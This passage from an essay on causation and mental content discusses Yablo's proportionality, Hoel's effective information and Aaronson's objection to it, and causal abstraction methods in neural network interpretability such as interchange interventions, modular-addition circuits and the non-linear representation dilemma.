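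Suppose a third cell receives the same spikes but fires only if two of them arrive in neighbouring slots, as they do in 64 of the 120 patterns. The spacing of the spikes causes this cell to fire, and their number is too general to be the cause. A single burst can therefore have effects at two different grains, so proportionality identifies the right grain for a particular effect, not for a whole brain. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* connects Yablo's idea with *causal feature learning*, a machine learning method that builds coarse variables by grouping fine-grained states with the same effects.

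Yablo also claimed that mental properties are related to physical ones as red is to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* objects that a specific property can't fall under two separate general properties in the way this requires. Mante's experiment on motion and colour illustrates the difficulty, because one pattern of activity in a monkey's prefrontal cortex is both a way of having a certain position on the motion axis and a way of having one on the colour axis. We can still use proportionality to look for the differences that matter without accepting that the coarse state is related to the fine one as red is to scarlet.

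Proportionality also raises a difficulty about content itself. A rat's place cells affect the next cells in the same way wherever the rat really is, so if exact spike times are too much detail, facts about the rat's surroundings or history seem to be too much detail as well. Yablo (2001), in *Superproportionality and mind-body relations*, answers that using proportionality this way would rule out all causal relations. Even if his answer fails, the difficulty would count only against content as a cause, and coarse vehicles would still have effects. But it does mean that proportionality can help us find vehicles without telling us what they are about.

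### Effective information

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, proposed a way to measure which grain has the strongest causal relations. Their measure, *effective information*, is the mutual information between the state a system is put into and the state that follows, when each possible state is chosen equally often. According to *Flickering Emergences*, this approximates an experiment, because the result doesn't depend on how often the system visits each state on its own.

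Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives the example of a system with eight states. Each of the first seven leads at random to one of those seven, with a probability of 1/7 each, and the eighth always leads to itself. If we choose each state equally often, all eight are equally likely to come next, with a probability of 1/8. Choosing one of the first seven raises the probability of each possible successor from 1/8 to 1/7, which gives log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. Choosing the eighth raises the probability of its successor from 1/8 to 1, which gives 3 bits. The average is

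(7 × 0.19 + 3) / 8 ≈ 0.54 bits.

If we group the first seven states together, we get two states, each of which leads only to itself. Choosing either one raises the probability that it comes next from ½ to 1, so the effective information is 1 bit. With 999 random states instead of seven, the effective information would fall to about 0.01 bits at the fine grain but would still be 1 bit at the coarse grain.

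In *Can the macro beat the micro?* (2016), Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues present such results as a challenge to the assumption behind causal exclusion, that the finest level is causally complete and leaves nothing for coarser levels to do. But the data-processing inequality implies that grouping states can't create information, so it is worth asking where the additional 0.46 bits come from. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the comparison changes the experiment. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, argues that the probabilities of the coarse states should follow from those of the fine states. In the eight-state system, we choose the eighth state one time in eight at the fine grain but half the time at the coarse grain. If we use the same frequencies at both grains, the difference disappears:

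| How often we choose the eighth state | Fine grain | Coarse grain |
|---|---|---|
| One time in eight | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares a coarse description to a code that makes better use of a noisy telephone line. The comparison is fair, because the eight-state system can transmit at most 1 bit per step, and we reach that maximum by treating the first seven states as one. The grouping therefore shows how to control the system efficiently. But it doesn't give the coarse state any influence that the fine states lack, so it is a weak answer to Kim.

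Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, acknowledges that critics have objected to the equal frequencies and that the original theory picked a single best scale, although brains and computers seem to work at several. His revised theory divides the causation among scales. One of its two measures divides the effective information at each scale by the maximum possible there, which in the example gives 0.54/3 = 0.18 at the fine grain and 1 at the coarse one. With Aaronson's frequencies the coarse grain would still score higher, at 0.54, but only because its maximum is 1 bit instead of 3.

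*Consilience in Causation* reports that more than a dozen other measures of causation can also be higher at a coarse grain. Their agreement is less impressive because Hoel also reports that all such measures are based on the same two quantities: how reliably a cause produces its effect and how rarely the effect occurs without that cause.

None of these measures shows whether a state has content. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* gives the example of a gas, whose pressure and temperature obey simple, exact laws although its molecules collide at random. The best causal grain for a gas is therefore coarse, but its pressure isn't about anything. Effective information depends only on how a system's states lead to its own later states, so the gas and a rat's hippocampus might well get the same score. A state can also have content without being a reliable cause. For example, an alarm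 cell may be about predators even if it often fails to make the animal run.

### Swapping states between runs

Effective information doesn't depend on what a system computes. To find out which states carry out which steps of a computation, we need a hypothesis about the steps. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that receives three whole numbers from 0 to 9 and outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. If so, some part of the network should hold the sum of the first two.

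Geiger's team tests such hypotheses with *interchange interventions*, which copy a state from one run of the network into another. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. We then run it on 4, 5 and 6 and save the state of the part that we think holds the sum of the first two numbers. Finally, we run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, replacing that part's state with the saved one. If the hypothesis is right, the network should add 4 + 5 to 3 and output 12.

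One such result wouldn't prove much, because we would also get 12 if the part held the sum of the last two numbers (1 + 5 + 6). Changing the saved run to 4, 5 and 9 separates these hypotheses:

| What the part holds | Output after saving from 4, 5, 6 | Output after saving from 4, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of the first two | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of the last two | 12 | 15 |
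| Sum of all three | 15 | 18 |

There are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs of runs. If every swap has the predicted result, and the same is true of the part that holds the third number, then the two-step algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. In general, suppose τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction if

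τ(the network's state after intervention i) = the algorithm's state after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a translation. Most interventions don't have one. In a symbolic program, for instance, exchanging all eight bits of ELEPHANT for those of another symbol corresponds to a change in the program, while changing its third bit usually doesn't.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps that have the predicted result. A swap that changes the answer shows that later parts of the network respond to the state, which a probe's success does not show.

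Geiger's team also tested whether two networks could tell if one complicated sentence, such as "every baker eats no bread", follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A network based on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time, and an older kind of network 46% of the time. An algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase can solve the task. The BERT network's states partly matched the steps of this algorithm, while the other network's did not.

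### Variables that share units

The method originally required each variable in the algorithm to have its own group of units. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to variables that share units, as the directions found by a sparse autoencoder do. The layer that represented four animals with two units shows why this is necessary. The sum of its activations was positive for large animals, and the first minus the second was positive for wild ones. The elephant was at (1, 0) and the dog at (−1, 0), so changing only the first unit from 1 to −1 changes both size and wildness.

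Suppose we want to change the elephant's size without changing its wildness. If we copy the first unit's activation from the dog, we get (−1, 0), which is the dog's pattern, so both properties change. If we copy the second unit's activation, nothing changes. The swap works if we turn the axes to line up with size and wildness, which means describing the elephant by the sum of its activations, 1, and their difference, 1. If we replace the sum with the dog's, −1, and keep the difference, we get (0, −1), the pattern for a fox, which is small and wild.

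*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, which finds suitable axes automatically. It leaves the network's weights unchanged and adjusts the rotation until swaps along the new axes have the results the algorithm predicts.

Researchers have applied causal abstraction to a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of things and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network that does this. For a pair of faces, let x and y each be 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. Two units compute ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x), so both are 0 if the faces match and one of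 them is 1 if they don't. The first unit is also 0 if only the second face smiles, so both units are needed to tell whether the faces match. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that the two units together represent whether the expressions are the same. In a network that learned the task by training, researchers found no groups of units that matched the steps of the algorithm, but rotating the activation space was enough to reveal those steps.

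This gives content to states in the middle of a network only if the network's inputs and outputs already have content, as Shea's account of clusters also requires. Explaining error requires something more. Suppose a network treats two different faces as the same and gives the wrong answer. We would like to say that it misrepresented the faces, but a slightly odder algorithm that makes an exception for those two faces would match the network perfectly, and by that algorithm's standard no intermediate state was wrong.

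Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer an algorithm that fits less well. This preference might be justified if the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it, or if simpler algorithms usually predict better. The first reason is more convincing, because correction gives the system its own standard for the state to meet.

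### Adding numbers on a circle

Researchers have worked out some small circuits in enough detail to say what the units do at each step. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small networks, built like language models, that had learned *modular addition*. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, much as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises a version with 113 numbers instead of a clock's 12.

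A network could memorise the answers, and at first these networks did. With more training, they developed a general method that turns addition into rotation. Each number a becomes a point on a circle with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle between one number and the next. To add b, the network uses the rules

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

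On a clock, w is 30 degrees, so nine is at 270 degrees and five is at 150. The first rule gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

With 113 numbers on one circle, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, barely below the correct answer's 1. The network therefore uses several circles. If one of them takes 40 turns to go through all the numbers, an answer that is off by one scores only −0.61 on it. An answer that is off by 65 scores 0.998 on that circle but −0.89 on the circle with a single turn. Even with both circles, some wrong answers score nearly as high as the correct one. An answer that is off by three, for example, scores 0.99 on the single-turn circle and 0.93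 on the other, so further circles help to separate it from the correct answer. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda's team found between three and eight such frequencies, or numbers of turns, in a network.

The sines and cosines are spread over many units, so listing what each unit does would be a poor way to find the algorithm. Nanda's team confirmed the algorithm by examining the weights and activations and by removing particular frequencies instead of particular units. The frequencies, rather than single units, match steps in the calculation, which makes them better candidates for vehicles of content. The circuit stays the same whichever numbers the network adds, so if anything represents the number nine, it is a state that passes through the circuit rather than the circuit itself.

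### Same answers, different algorithms

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named the method above the "Clock" and described another way a network can add correctly, the "Pizza". Some networks learned it when the researchers changed their design or training settings. The Pizza starts with similar circles but averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. On a clock, the midpoint between nine and five lies in the direction of seven, and doubling seven gives fourteen, or two o'clock. The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart on the circle, so a single circle gives a weak signal for some pairs, and the network needs other circles to compensate.

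We therefore can't infer from correct answers which algorithm a network uses. The networks may still share some vehicles, since both methods represent numbers as points on circles and differ in what later units do with those points. The number of circles also varies with the network's design. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes that simple one-layer networks use up to half as many circles as there are numbers, or 56 circles for 113 numbers, while others use far fewer. It proposes that all these networks share a more abstract algorithm, so whether two of them count as running the same algorithm depends on how much detail we leave out.

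Larger models may not typically use the circular method, even for problems that seem to suit it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

### How any algorithm can fit any network

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations of a layer's axes. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and a network might represent a variable in a more complicated way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow any reversible map from a layer's states to the algorithm's variables. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

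- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof covers swaps between states that actual inputs produce, which are the swaps that researchers normally test.

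The network that adds three numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose it never computes the sum of the first two numbers. Because every input produces a different state, a complicated enough map can still identify the input from the state and translate the state for 1, 2 and 3 into "first sum 3, third number 3". When we replace the first sum with 9, the map has to translate "first sum 9, third number 3" back into a state of the network. The map does the addition here, by giving a state that makes the network output 12. The third condition guarantees that such a state exists, so the network gives the predicted answer without ever computing the first sum.

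A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. One experiment used the task with two pairs, where guessing would be right about half the time. In another, Pythia language models had to finish sentences about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names occur.

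| Network | Can it do the task? | Swaps with the predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on pairs | Yes | Nearly all, at every layer |
| The same network with random weights | No | Over 80% |
| Pythia with random weights | No | 100% |
| Largest Pythia tested, fully trained | Yes | Nearly all |

These figures are for the most complicated maps. The results for random networks go beyond the proof, which assumes that the network solves the task. A Pythia model with random weights has learned nothing about names, so it can't be using the proposed algorithm. The two smallest Pythia models hadn't learned the task by the end of training, but the researchers could still match them to the algorithm. The match was less accurate than when the models' weights were random.

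The maps sometimes failed. One of the three algorithms for the task with pairs begins by copying the first item, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the maps weren't powerful enough to find the item, although the network's states seemed to contain it. The maps for Pythia worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that hadn't occurred in training, so they had learned something about the familiar names that didn't carry over to others.

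### Which maps to allow

The simplest response is to keep the restriction to linear maps. When Sutter's team tested the largest Pythia model at different stages of training, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most complicated maps were nearly perfect from the start. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them. They recommend linear maps where researchers have reason to think the network represents a variable linearly. Elsewhere, researchers would have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

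Linear maps can also be too restrictive. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by encoding each symbol in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's magnitude. A linear map would miss part of this code, even though the network uses it. They report no known case of a large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, but nobody has shown that none exist.

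Even linear maps can find things that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that such maps can link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper adds that the model may still represent the intended variable in some other way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter set of linear maps, which can't magnify any state, but the maps between a given network and algorithm still aren't unique.

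Another possibility is to allow only interventions on states that represent something. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider this restriction because many philosophers think computation requires representation. It would rule out the fingerprint list, but using it to find out which states have content would be circular.

We can avoid this circularity by asking what the network itself could do with a state. If the hypothesis is that a network adds two numbers before it adds a third, the map must not do any adding. A map should also work for inputs that the researchers didn't use to find it. The maps for Pythia failed this test with new names. Where possible, researchers can also explain how the weights produce each step, as Nanda's team did for the circles. If a map for a random network only recognises inputs, the network's weights contain no such steps to explain.
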